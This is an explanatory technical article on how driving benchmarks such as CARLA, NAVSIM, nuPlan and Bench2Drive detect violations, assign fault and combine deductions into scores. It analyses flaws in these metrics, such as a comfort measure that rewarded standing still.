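# Penalty-Based Scoring of Agent Behaviour: Deductions for Violations in Self-Driving Cars and Other AI Agents

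## What a penalty-based score is

A penalty-based score rates an agent on both whether it completes its task and how it behaves along the way. The agent earns credit for completing the task and loses some of it for each bad event on a fixed list. Developers of self-driving cars rely on such scores, and the same method works for any system that acts in many steps, such as a language model that uses software tools.

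A car crosses a town, runs a red light, clips a parked car and reaches its destination on time. A score based only on arrival gives this drive full marks. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules of a public benchmark for driving software, the same drive earns about 48 points out of 100, assuming the parked car counts as a vehicle and nothing else goes wrong.

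### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that picks its next action based on its current situation. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the record of every state and action in that run. An outcome score depends only on how the trajectory ends. A violation is an event during the run that a penalty-based score penalises (CARLA calls it an "infraction"), and a deduction is how much the violation lowers the score. Some scores subtract deductions, while others apply them by multiplying the score by a factor below one.

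CARLA's rules include a sample of the result file an evaluator receives. In the sample, the car ran a red light, and the file lists the light's number and map coordinates. The car then strayed too far from its assigned route, which ended the run after 25.4% of the distance.

Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and the sum of these numbers over the run is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the return G of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards. For a run that passes through T states, and so has T − 1 steps, this is

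$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

Here r_1 is the reward for the first step, r_2 the reward for the second, and so on. Each reward depends on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. (Control engineers flip the sign and call the same quantity cost. In utility theory it is utility.)

Suppose the drive above takes 400 steps and the car earns 0.25 points for each. It loses 20 points on the step where it crosses the red light and 30 on the step where it touches the parked car. The return is 100 − 20 − 30 = 50. An outcome score fits the same formula, with a reward of zero on every step except the last, where it is 100. One run is weak evidence about a policy, so evaluators average over many runs.

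### Why score anything before the end

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of city driving, with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather, in which a driving program controls a simulated car. Its first results show that a car can reach its destination despite driving badly. A public leaderboard, added later, tests each program on set routes through situations such as lane merges, roundabouts and emergency vehicles that need room to pass.

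In the 2017 experiments a drive succeeded if the car reached its goal within a time limit, which was the time the best path would take at 10 km/h. Collisions went into a log and did not end the drive. If the car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and put a new one somewhere else. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared several systems, among them a modular pipeline, with separate parts for seeing, planning and steering, and a network that had learned to imitate recorded human driving. These are the results for the hardest task, a town with traffic and pedestrians, in the town and weather where the systems had trained:

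| | Modular pipeline | Imitation learning |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the goal | 77% | 83% |
| Km between collisions with cars | 16.4 | 3.26 |
| Km between collisions with static objects | 10.0 | 5.38 |
| Km between collisions with pedestrians | 18.9 | 6.35 |

The imitation learner reached its goal slightly more often than the pipeline, but it hit other cars about five times as often. Across all three kinds of collision, the imitation learner had roughly one per 1.5 km and the pipeline had one per 4.7 km. The goals were 770 metres away on average, so the imitation learner hit something about once every two drives, yet 83% of its drives still counted as successes.

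*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that an arrival counted as a success "regardless of what happened during the episode". Its replacement benchmark, NoCrash, fails any drive with a collision above a set magnitude. NoCrash would probably have failed the drive with the parked car, but it would not have failed a drive for the red light alone, because it reports traffic-light violations separately and lets the car continue unless a collision follows.

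Most dangerous acts cause no harm, so a crash count can miss them. Suppose, for illustration, that one red-light run in 200 leads to a crash, and that a tester watches 100 drives with one such run in each. The chance of seeing no crash is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%, so the tester would probably record 100 violations and no crashes. Deductions for violations therefore serve as a proxy for harm that a test may be too short to show.

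Another reason is that a score given only at the end of a drive is hard to learn from. Knox and colleagues note that much of a drive's value lies at its end, for instance in whether the car reached the goal, and that a drive can last minutes or hours. This makes it hard to work out which actions deserve credit or blame. At ten decisions a second, a 20-minute drive contains 12,000 actions, and a single "failed" at the end doesn't show which of them were wrong.

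A score with deductions can lose the same information if the learner sees only the total. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving model on simulated plans paired with their scores. They observe that a plan may score zero because the car hit another car or because it stood still, and the total does not show which. So they also give the model the separate components, such as collisions, progress and traffic-light compliance. For staying on the road and for the time left before a possible collision, they supply a value for each moment of the plan.

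### The advice against it

The standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto on reinforcement learning, warn against rewarding intermediate behaviour. Knox and colleagues condense their advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". An agent may pursue the intermediate target at the expense of the real one. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In Knox and colleagues' driving example, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian or a vehicle that is behaving unpredictably.

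This is a good argument against some deductions, but I would be wrong to stretch it to all of them.

People want to avoid a collision for its own sake, even though it happens partway through a drive. Knox and colleagues list collisions and obeying the law among the things a driving score should cover, along with progress, travel time, fuel and the passengers' experience. A deduction for a crash therefore measures an outcome in their sense. A deduction for drifting from the centre of the lane is guidance on how to drive, which researchers call reward shaping when they add it to make learning easier. A deduction for running a red light falls between the two, because breaking the law matters in itself but much of what makes it bad is the risk of a crash.

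### How people grade drivers

The British driving test uses a penalty-based score with a pass mark. According to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate passes with no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous faults. A driving fault is not potentially dangerous, a serious fault is potentially dangerous, and a dangerous fault involves actual danger to people or property.

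The examiners' manual, *Guide to assessment and marking*, illustrates the scale with a junction. A candidate who looks before pulling out, but misjudges the distance of an approaching vehicle and makes it slow down, gets a driving fault as long as safety was not affected. A candidate who pulls out without looking properly gets a serious fault and fails, even if the road was empty, because somebody might have been there. If the examiner has to step in to prevent a collision, the fault is dangerous.

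Failing to respond to a red light breaks the law, so it is also a serious fault. Examiners ask whether each fault would fail the candidate if the rest of the drive had been perfect. Good driving elsewhere cannot make up for a serious fault. CARLA's leaderboard is more lenient, because a car that completes its route with a single red-light violation and no other violations keeps about 71 of its 100 points.

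Examiners must use judgement when marking minor faults, as well as applying the limit of 15. They must not mark the same error twice, but a candidate who keeps repeating one minor fault can fail, since the habit may become dangerous. To decide whether to record a minor fault, the examiner imagines it is the sixteenth and asks whether it could justify a fail.

The driving test uses a route so that the examiner can watch the candidate drive, and reaching a particular place hardly matters. *What happens during the test* explains that a wrong turning is not a fault and that the examiner helps the candidate back onto the route. CARLA's leaderboard also measures whether the software can complete a trip, and a run ends if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route.

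### One score, three uses

A driving test result determines whether one person may drive. Developers of driving software use the same score to rank finished systems, choose among candidate plans, and train new systems. The NAVSIM benchmark's score has been used for all three.

*NAVSIM* (Dauner et al., 2024) is a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The driving software receives sensor data up to a given moment and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simplified simulation then moves the car along that plan, while other road users move as they did in the recording, without reacting to the car. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. The test scenes exclude easy cases. On these scenes, a car that just holds its speed and direction scores 22 out of 100, and the human drivers in the recordings score 95.

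The score is older than the benchmark and takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a planner (the part of driving software that decides the path and speed for the next few seconds). That planner generated several candidate plans and used the score to pick one. Dauner and colleagues then adopted the score to rank other people's systems, and later researchers used it as a training signal. In *NoRD* (2026), for example, it is one of three terms in the reward for a driving model.

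*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty-based score at every stage. For each training scene, the method generates thousands of variants of the recorded human path and scores each one in simulation. The planner learns to produce plans like the variants that score at least 95 and pass further checks. A second component learns from both good and bad variants to predict a plan's score. When the system drives, it generates 64 candidate plans and follows the one with the highest predicted score. The version trained on the most data scores 95.6 on the benchmark.

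The prediction is necessary because a planner has to choose before the other cars have moved, so it can only estimate its score. An evaluator who ranks systems works after the fact, with a record of where every other car went. For training, the scores also have to provide enough examples of good behaviour to learn from. Li and colleagues scored 8,192 stock paths in every training scene and found the results heavily skewed towards zero, so they sampled the rare good paths more often.

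Using one score to train planners, choose their plans and rank them in competitions also means that anything the score omits is missing from all three stages. The first version of the NAVSIM score has no component for traffic lights, so a planner could go through every stage without losing points for running a red light in itself. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) lists a traffic-light check among the nine components of the second version.

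## Detecting a violation and deciding who is at fault

A scoring program must detect a violation, such as running a red light, before it can deduct points. It uses a log of the car's positions, speeds and headings, a map, and the movements of other road users. It measures something in the log, such as how far the car strays over the edge of the road, and compares the result with a limit. It then groups the moments that violate the limit into events and, in some benchmarks, determines whether the car was at fault.

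Grouping frames matters because a single violation can span many of them. nuPlan (2023), a benchmark that uses recorded driving from four cities, registers a collision when the box around the car overlaps the box around another object. At ten frames a second, a two-second overlap fills 20 frames, but the scorer counts it as one collision and ignores that object for the rest of the run.

### CARLA's events

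A simulator makes detection easier, since it knows the state of every traffic light and the position of every pedestrian. CARLA's leaderboard uses these events:

| Event | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car hits a pedestrian, a vehicle or a static object | Deduction, by type |
| Red light or stop sign | The car runs it | Deduction |
| Emergency vehicle | The car fails to yield | Deduction |
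| Minimum speed | The car is too slow for nearby traffic, checked at each quarter of the route | Deduction that grows with the shortfall |
| Scenario timeout | A situation holds the car up for four minutes | Deduction, then the car may continue |
| Off-road driving | The car leaves the road | No credit for that distance |
| Route deviation | The car is more than 30 metres from its route | The run ends |
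| Blocked | The car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds | The run ends |

Technical failures, such as an error in the driving program, also end a run.

The minimum-speed check stops a car from earning full marks by driving very slowly past every hazard. A car that gets stuck in the first quarter of the route never reaches a check, but it also earns little for distance. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes with one difficult situation each, leaves this deduction out of its driving score. *SimLingo* (2025) explains that Bench2Drive reports speed separately as "efficiency".

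Off-road driving is unusual because the off-road stretch earns no points, but there is no further deduction. A car that covers 10% of its route on the grass and drives the rest perfectly therefore ends with about 90 points. Driving along a pavement loses as many points as driving the same distance along an empty verge, unless the car hits something.

### The cost of a wrong turn

CARLA has no fixed deduction for a wrong turn. The driving program receives its route as a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with an instruction such as "turn left at the intersection". A car that misses a turn is soon more than 30 metres from its route, which ends the run, and it earns nothing for the rest of the route. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* already contained this 30-metre rule.

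The number of points lost therefore depends on where the mistake happens. On a one-kilometre route with no other violations, a wrong turn after 200 metres leaves the car with about 20 points, and one after 900 metres leaves it with about 90. A car that completes the route but runs one red light scores about 71, so a wrong turn in the last 29% of the route loses fewer points than a red light. A wrong turn in the first half loses more points than hitting a pedestrian, which leaves a car that completes the route with a score of 50.

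The car in CARLA's sample result file strayed from its 531-metre route after about 135 metres and lost roughly 75 points of route completion. It would have lost about 6 points if it had made the same mistake 30 metres before the destination.

This is reasonable for measuring how much of the trip the software completed, but it is a poor measure of how bad the mistake was. A human who misses a turn drives round the block. Software might manage that too, but the run usually ends before it can. A smaller mistake may go unpenalised. For example, a car can enter the wrong side street, stop after 20 metres and come back without triggering the shutdown.

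nuPlan handles wrong turns through its progress measure. Its scenarios last up to 15 seconds, and the car makes progress only on roads that the human driver took in the recording. After a wrong turn the run continues, but progress stops growing. If the car's total stays at or below a fifth of the human's, the whole score is zero.

### Who is to blame for a collision

In NAVSIM and one of nuPlan's test modes, the other traffic follows its recorded path and doesn't react to the car being tested. Suppose the human driver went through a junction at 40 km/h with a van behind, but the software brakes there for a cyclist. The van keeps to its recorded path and runs into the car. If every collision counted, the car would lose points for being more careful than the human. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives this lack of reaction as the reason for penalising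 only at-fault collisions.

nuPlan assigns fault by the type of contact:

- If the car is standing still, it is not at fault.
- If it hits something that is standing still, it is at fault.
- If its front hits a moving road user, it is at fault.
- If a moving road user hits its rear, it is not at fault.
- If the contact is on the side, it is at fault only when it is not fully inside one lane, for instance during a lane change.

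NAVSIM's rules are similar, but a side collision in an intersection also counts. Li and colleagues add side collisions that happen while the car is off the drivable area.

The penalty also depends on the type of object hit. In both benchmarks, an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist sets the score to zero. Hitting one traffic cone, barrier or other static object halves it, and hitting a second sets it to zero. nuPlan also calculates how violent each at-fault collision was, but the score uses only the number of collisions, so hitting a vehicle at walking pace lowers the score as much as hitting the same vehicle at 60 km/h.

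The rule depends only on the moment of contact, not on how the situation arose. If a car cuts in just ahead of a fast van and brakes, and the van hits its rear, the car is not at fault under this rule. NAVSIM's time-to-collision check doesn't catch this either, because it discards vehicles behind the car. A replay can't show whether a real van driver would have braked in time, and the rule resolves that doubt in the car's favour. The problem is smaller in CARLA, where other traffic reacts. CARLA's published rules sort collisions by what the car hit and do not mention fault.

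Responsibility can also be unclear within the car. In Bench2Drive, a controller turns a driving model's planned path into steering. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the default controller often discards the model's steering and aims at the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off on a ten-route test, the driving score of the model VAD stayed at 52, but that of UniAD fell from 53 to 20, because much of its score had come from the controller.

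### Just inside the limit

Most detectors use a threshold to turn a measured quantity into a pass or a fail, and benchmarks set different thresholds. nuPlan lets a corner of the car go 0.3 metres over the edge of the road, because the box around the car is slightly too large. NAVSIM's definition has no such margin. *nuReasoning* (2026), which presents a benchmark for rare driving situations, widens the road by 0.5 metres. A car that goes 20 centimetres over the edge therefore fails only in NAVSIM, and at 40 centimetres it also fails in nuPlan.

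For driving against traffic, nuPlan measures how far the car moves in the wrong direction within one second. Up to 2 metres gets full marks, more than 6 metres gets zero, and anything between gets half. These limits are equivalent to speeds of 7.2 and 21.6 km/h, so a car that drives in the oncoming lane at 7 km/h for a 15-second scenario covers 29 metres the wrong way and keeps full marks. NAVSIM's second version uses the same two distances and, as *CodeWAM* (2026) notes, excludes intersections. This version also has a lane-keeping check, which the car fails by staying more than 0.5 metres from the centre line for 2 seconds. The car can therefore pass the check while repeatedly swinging a metre off centre, as long as each swing lasts only 1.9 seconds.

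A planner that maximises the score has a reason to drive right up to each limit, because progress earns points and nothing is deducted until the limit is crossed. nuPlan's time-to-collision check, for example, projects the car and everyone nearby forward at their current speed and heading, and the car passes if the first contact is more than 0.95 seconds away. At 50 km/h, a stationary vehicle 0.95 seconds ahead is 13 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 7.3 m/s², above nuPlan's own comfort limit of 4.05 m/s². The car can therefore pass the safety check when only emergency braking would prevent a crash.

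Once a car breaks a pass-or-fail limit, further or worse violations don't lower its score on that check. nuPlan's comfort check covers acceleration, turning, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The limits come from recorded human driving, and the car has to meet all of them for the entire scenario. A car that brakes at 4.1 m/s² for a moment loses all its comfort points, just as it would for braking at 8 m/s².

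A graded measure avoids this. nuPlan uses one for speeding, and *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving software, gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sum_t e_t\,\Delta t}{e_{\max}\,T}\right)$$

Here e_t is the speed above the limit at each step, Δt is the length of a step, T is the length of the scenario, and e_max is 2.23 m/s (5 mph). A car that drives 2 m/s over the limit for 5 of 15 seconds scores 1 − 10/33.45, or about 0.70. Each further second of speeding lowers the score until it reaches zero. A car that drives 10 m/s over the limit for one second also scores about 0.70, although this is probably more dangerous.

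### False alarms and the human driver

Labels on recordings of real traffic contain mistakes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) infers the state of traffic lights in the nuPlan dataset from the movement of vehicles. A lane's light is probably green if vehicles are crossing the junction from that lane, and probably red if they are standing or slowing down before the junction. On about 1,000 frames that people labelled by hand, this method was right 68.7% of the time, slightly better than a camera-based detector at 66.4%. It has particular trouble when a light changes, because drivers take time to react.

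NAVSIM's first version had no traffic-light check because its recordings come from nuPlan. Dauner and colleagues tried one, but it frequently flagged human drivers for red lights they had not run. Other checks misfired too. In the unselected scenes, human drivers failed the drivable-area check about 3% of the time, and Dauner and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the oversized box around the car. They removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, but this could not deal with all false alarms. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) points out that the selection score covered neither lane keeping nor traffic lights.

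The second version of the score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), adds both checks and a filter against false alarms. The filter compares the software with the human driver in the same scene. For a component m, such as traffic-light compliance, *CodeWAM* states it as

$$\tilde{m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_{\text{human}} = 0 \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the human scored zero on a component, the software gets full marks on it. The scene stays in the test and the other components still count. *WA-JEPA* (2026) adds that this filter applies only to the original recorded scenes, not to the synthetic ones in the second stage of the test.

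According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the filter is meant to reduce the effect of labelling errors and to allow manoeuvres that the situation justifies. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the human passes it on the wrong side of the road at 30 km/h. The human travels more than 6 metres in a second and so scores zero for driving direction, and the filter then restores full marks to software that does the same. Without the filter, the software would have to wait behind the van or lose its entire score for the scene.

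The filter misses some cases. If the human passes the van at 15 km/h, the human gets half marks instead of zero, so the filter doesn't apply, and software that copies the manoeuvre exactly loses half its score. The filter also can't help when a wrong label affects only the software, for instance because the human had stopped before the junction for some other reason.

The filter can also excuse too much, because it checks only whether the human committed the same kind of violation, not the same act. If the human crossed to the wrong side of the road to pass the van, the software can stay there long after passing it without losing points for driving direction. If the human actually ran a red light, the software can run it too. The risk is smaller for collisions and for leaving the road, because human drivers score 100 on both in NAVSIM's selected training scenes, so the filter has no violations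 to cancel there.

The filter is also used in training. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* examines the code that produces labels for GTRS, a planner that learns to score a fixed set of paths. When the human scores zero on a component, the code overwrites that component's scores with ones. The planner then learns that every path in the set was acceptable in that respect, including paths much worse than the human's.

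According to *DriveFuture* (2026), some published EPDMS results come from an early implementation that could still penalise software for a violation the human driver had also committed. The corrected code recalculates the total after filtering out such violations. A gap between two published scores may therefore be due to different versions of the code.

### A comfort measure that rewarded standing still

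Bench2Drive applies nuPlan's comfort limits to longer drives. One rough moment would make almost any complete route fail, so Bench2Drive splits the route into one-second segments of 20 frames and reports the percentage of segments in which every frame stays within the limits.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found four errors in the code. It assumes ten measurements a second, but CARLA records 20. It smooths the data over too few frames, so noise looks like rough driving. It checks the rate of turning against a limit meant for changes in that rate. It also compares degrees with limits in radians, which makes the turning limits about 57 times too strict. nuPlan allows a car to turn at 0.95 radians, or 54 degrees, per second. The code instead fails a car that turns faster than 0.95 degrees per second, so a right-angle turn would have to take more than a minute and a half to count as comfortable.

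As a result, a moving car failed almost every segment and a stationary car passed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight driving models on all 220 routes and found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and the share of time spent stationary. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Time stationary | Original comfort | Errors fixed | Scored by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
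| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 |

VAD and UniAD had the highest original comfort scores of all eight models and the lowest driving scores. They often got stuck, and the original comfort metric counted every second they were stationary as comfortable.

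Fixing the errors reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stationary car still collected a comfortable segment every second. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal lengths and scored those, so a stationary car adds nothing to its score. The correlation fell to 0.06. Because they designed the new measure to remove this correlation, they treat the result as confirmation that the correction works, not as independent evidence that the new measure is a better measure of comfort.

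Faster models were expected to give a rougher ride, so a separate check compared comfort with speed. The correlation was −0.69 for the new measure and −0.41 for the original. This is encouraging, but eight models are too few to settle whether the new measure is better.

The faulty measure had also made it look as though models had to drive roughly to score well, because its comfort scores had a correlation of −0.73 with driving score. Once Aghajanzadeh and colleagues adjusted the measure for speed, comfort and driving score showed no clear relationship.

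Even after the correction, the limits describe ordinary human driving, while Bench2Drive's routes contain emergencies. A car that rightly brakes at 6 m/s² to avoid a crash still fails the comfort check for that stretch of road. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) left comfort out of their own later Bench2Drive tests because of problems with measuring it.

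## Combining deductions into one number

After the detectors list a drive's violations, a formula turns the list into a score. CARLA has used three formulas since 2019. A car that completes its route but runs five red lights gets 85 points under the 2019 formula, 17 under the Leaderboard 2.0 formula and 33 under the current one. NAVSIM computes a weighted average and sets the score to zero or cuts it sharply if the car fails certain conditions, called gates.

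### Subtraction

The 2019 CARLA challenge took a fixed number of points off for each violation. del Egido Sierra, Pérez Gil and Bergasa Pascual, in *Autonomous Vehicle Control in CARLA Challenge*, give the score for one route as

$$\text{score} = \max(100\,C - I,\; 0)$$

Here C is the share of the route the car completed and I is the sum of its deductions. The deduction was 3 points for running a red light, 9 for hitting a pedestrian, and 2 each for entering the oncoming lane and driving onto a pavement.

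Running one red light on a completed route therefore leaves 97 points, and running five leaves 85. Each red light deducts 3 points, no matter how many the car has already run or how much of the route it completes, until the score reaches zero. Further violations then have no effect. For example, a car that hits another vehicle and completes only 5% of the route already has a score of zero.

### Multiplication

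Leaderboard 1.0 replaced subtraction with multiplication. The driving score for a route became R × P, where R is route completion in percent and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1:

$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

The car commits n_j violations of type j, and each one multiplies its score by p_j. CARLA set p_j at 0.70 for running a red light and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, so a car that does both once keeps 42% of its points. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept the formula and added factors for blocking an emergency vehicle, scenario timeouts and driving too slowly.

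A penalty factor removes a share of the car's score, so running a red light deducts 30 points if the car completes the route and 6 points if it completes only a fifth of it.

Bench2Drive still uses the product, but without the factor for slow driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with the slow-driving penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which also relax the time limit.

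### CARLA's current formula

Leaderboard 2.1 arrived in March 2025, after teams had found that stopping early could raise their scores. It keeps R × P but calculates P as a reciprocal:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

Each type of violation now has a coefficient c_j, and a larger coefficient means a larger deduction. These are the values in all three systems:

| Violation | Points off, 2019 | Factor, 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient, 2.1 | P after one, 2.1 |
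|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.588 |
| Hitting a static object | 6 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Red light | 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.800 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | – | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Scenario timeout | – | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Driving too slowly, per check | – | 0.70 at worst (2.0 only) | up to 0.40 | 0.714 at worst |

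For a single violation, the new coefficients give almost the same result as the old factors, but the formulas diverge as violations accumulate. With both a red light violation and a vehicle collision, the new formula gives 1/(1 + 0.4 + 0.7), or 0.48, while the old one, which multiplies the factors, gives 0.42.

CARLA describes the change as a move from an exponential score to a linear one, but only the sum in the denominator is linear. The score falls more slowly as violations add up. CARLA also advises against comparing results from 2.0 and 2.1, which is sensible because the two formulas give a bad drive very different scores.

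### Repeated violations cost less and less

The next table shows the score for a completed route with up to five red-light violations and no others. The number in brackets is how much the latest violation lowered the score.

| Red lights | Subtraction (2019) | Product (2.0) | Reciprocal (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 97 (3) | 70.0 (30.0) | 71.4 (28.6) |
| 2 | 94 (3) | 49.0 (21.0) | 55.6 (15.9) |
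| 3 | 91 (3) | 34.3 (14.7) | 45.5 (10.1) |
| 4 | 88 (3) | 24.0 (10.3) | 38.5 (7.0) |
| 5 | 85 (3) | 16.8 (7.2) | 33.3 (5.1) |

Under the product, each red light deducts 30% of the remaining score. Under the reciprocal, the percentage itself falls, from 29% for the first red light to 13% for the fifth. From the eighth red light on, the reciprocal deducts slightly more points than the product, but only because almost none of the score remains under the product.

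This effect doesn't depend on the type of violation. Under either formula, a car with a clean record loses 50 points if it hits a pedestrian at the end of its route, while a car that has already run five red lights loses only about 8, even though the collision is just as harmful. A car that has done badly has few points left to lose, so a planner that maximises this score gains little by driving carefully for the rest of the route.

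If a score can't go below zero, repeated violations must eventually deduct less. If each red light subtracted 30 points from a score of 100, the fourth would remove the last 10 points and the fifth would remove none. The 2019 rules could keep the deduction constant over so many violations only because each deduction was small.

Shrinking costs also reward a policy for concentrating its violations in a few drives. Suppose a car completes ten routes and runs ten red lights in total:

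| | Subtraction | Product | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red light on each route | 97.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| All ten on one route | 97.0 | 90.3 | 92.0 |

There is a case for this if the ten violations have a single cause, such as low sun in the camera on one route. But the car still crossed ten junctions on red, and the average rises by about 20 points. For the same reason, the score depends on how the benchmark divides up the driving. Under the current formula, running five red lights on one long route reduces the score to 33, but if the same drive is split into five routes with one violation each, the average is 71.

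### Gates and a weighted average

NAVSIM scores a four-second plan, so it has less need to count repeated events. Its Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, combines five components:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits one static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it.
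- EP (ego progress, where "ego" means the car under test) runs from 0 to 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car keeps the required time gap and 0 if it doesn't.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within their limits and 0 otherwise.

NC and DAC are the gates. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which presents a planner that ranks its own candidate plans with this kind of score, explains that one failed gate makes the product zero, while the terms in the average allow a compromise, for example between comfort and progress.

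*NAVSIM* scores progress by dividing the distance the car covers along the route by an estimate of how far it could have gone without a collision or leaving the road, computed with a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed. Human drivers cover only 87.5% of that distance on average. This explains almost all of the gap between their score of 94.8 and a perfect 100, since their only other loss is 0.1 points on comfort.

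Suppose a car makes 80% of the reference progress and has full marks elsewhere. Its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12 = 11/12, or 0.917. If it also clips a traffic cone, NC falls to ½ and the score to 0.458. If it leaves the road, the score is zero, whatever its other marks. If it instead fails only the time-to-collision check, the score is 6/12, or 0.50, so following too closely lowers the score nearly as much as hitting the cone.

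A car that stands still gets no progress points, but if it passes every other check, it scores 7/12, or about 58 out of 100, rather than the zero that Li and colleagues mention.

The gates stop good driving from making up for a crash in the same scene, but slightly more progress in other scenes can make up for it in the average. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 collisions in 12,146 test scenes for its planner. Even if every collision set its scene's score to zero, the average would fall by only half a point. About 1.2 percentage points of extra progress in every scene would offset that.

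### The extended score

The second version of the benchmark uses EPDMS, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out as

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The new gates are driving direction compliance (DDC), which can be 0, ½ or 1, and traffic light compliance (TLC), which is 0 or 1. LK is the lane-keeping check. History comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC) replace the old comfort term. HC covers the plan together with the car's motion just before it, and EC tests whether successive plans fit together smoothly. The filter that removes penalties for violations the human driver also committed applies to the components before the formula combines them.

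The first version of the software already checked driving direction, but *Driving on Registers* lists the check's exponent in PDMS as 0. Any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, and a complete failure also counts as 1, so a plan loses no points for going down the wrong side of the road. *ReactDrive* (2026), which uses the original score, reports driving direction separately.

Adding terms to an average also reduces the weight of the existing ones. Progress falls from 5/12 (42%) of the PDMS average to 5/16 (31%) of the new one. The car with 80% progress and full marks elsewhere rises from 91.7 to 93.8 without driving any differently. The stationary car rises from 58 to 69, provided it passes the new checks. A designer who wanted only to add a lane-keeping check would also have reduced the penalty for slow driving.

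The benchmark's hardest test applies EPDMS twice. In the method of Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, the planner first makes a four-second plan from a recorded moment. It then plans again from several positions where the car might have ended up, using camera images that software rendered before the test. The combined score is

$$S = s_1 \sum_i w_i\, s_{2,i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

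Here s_1 is the score of the first plan, s_{2,i} is the score from the i-th new position, d_i is the distance from that position to the end of the first plan, and σ² is 0.1 square metres. A position half a metre from the endpoint gets 29% of the weight of an exact match, and one a metre away gets less than 1%. The closest few positions therefore decide the second-stage score. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and a weighted 0.6 in the second gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 overall.

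Cao and colleagues tested whether multiplying the stages was the best choice. They ran 83 planners through both this test and nuPlan's full simulation, in which a planner keeps updating its plan as the scene changes. They compared multiplication with a plain average of the stages, and with a hybrid that multiplied the gates and averaged everything else. Multiplication matched the full simulation's results most closely. They suggest this is because most components are either 0 or 1. With a plain average, a car that crashed in the first four seconds could still get half the total score for driving well in the next four.

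This is stronger evidence than most aggregation rules have, but it is limited to that benchmark. The comparison also left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, because nuPlan's simulation does not support them.

### Counting only clean drives

Bench2Drive reports a success rate next to its driving score:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{routes completed in time with no violations}}{\text{all routes}}$$

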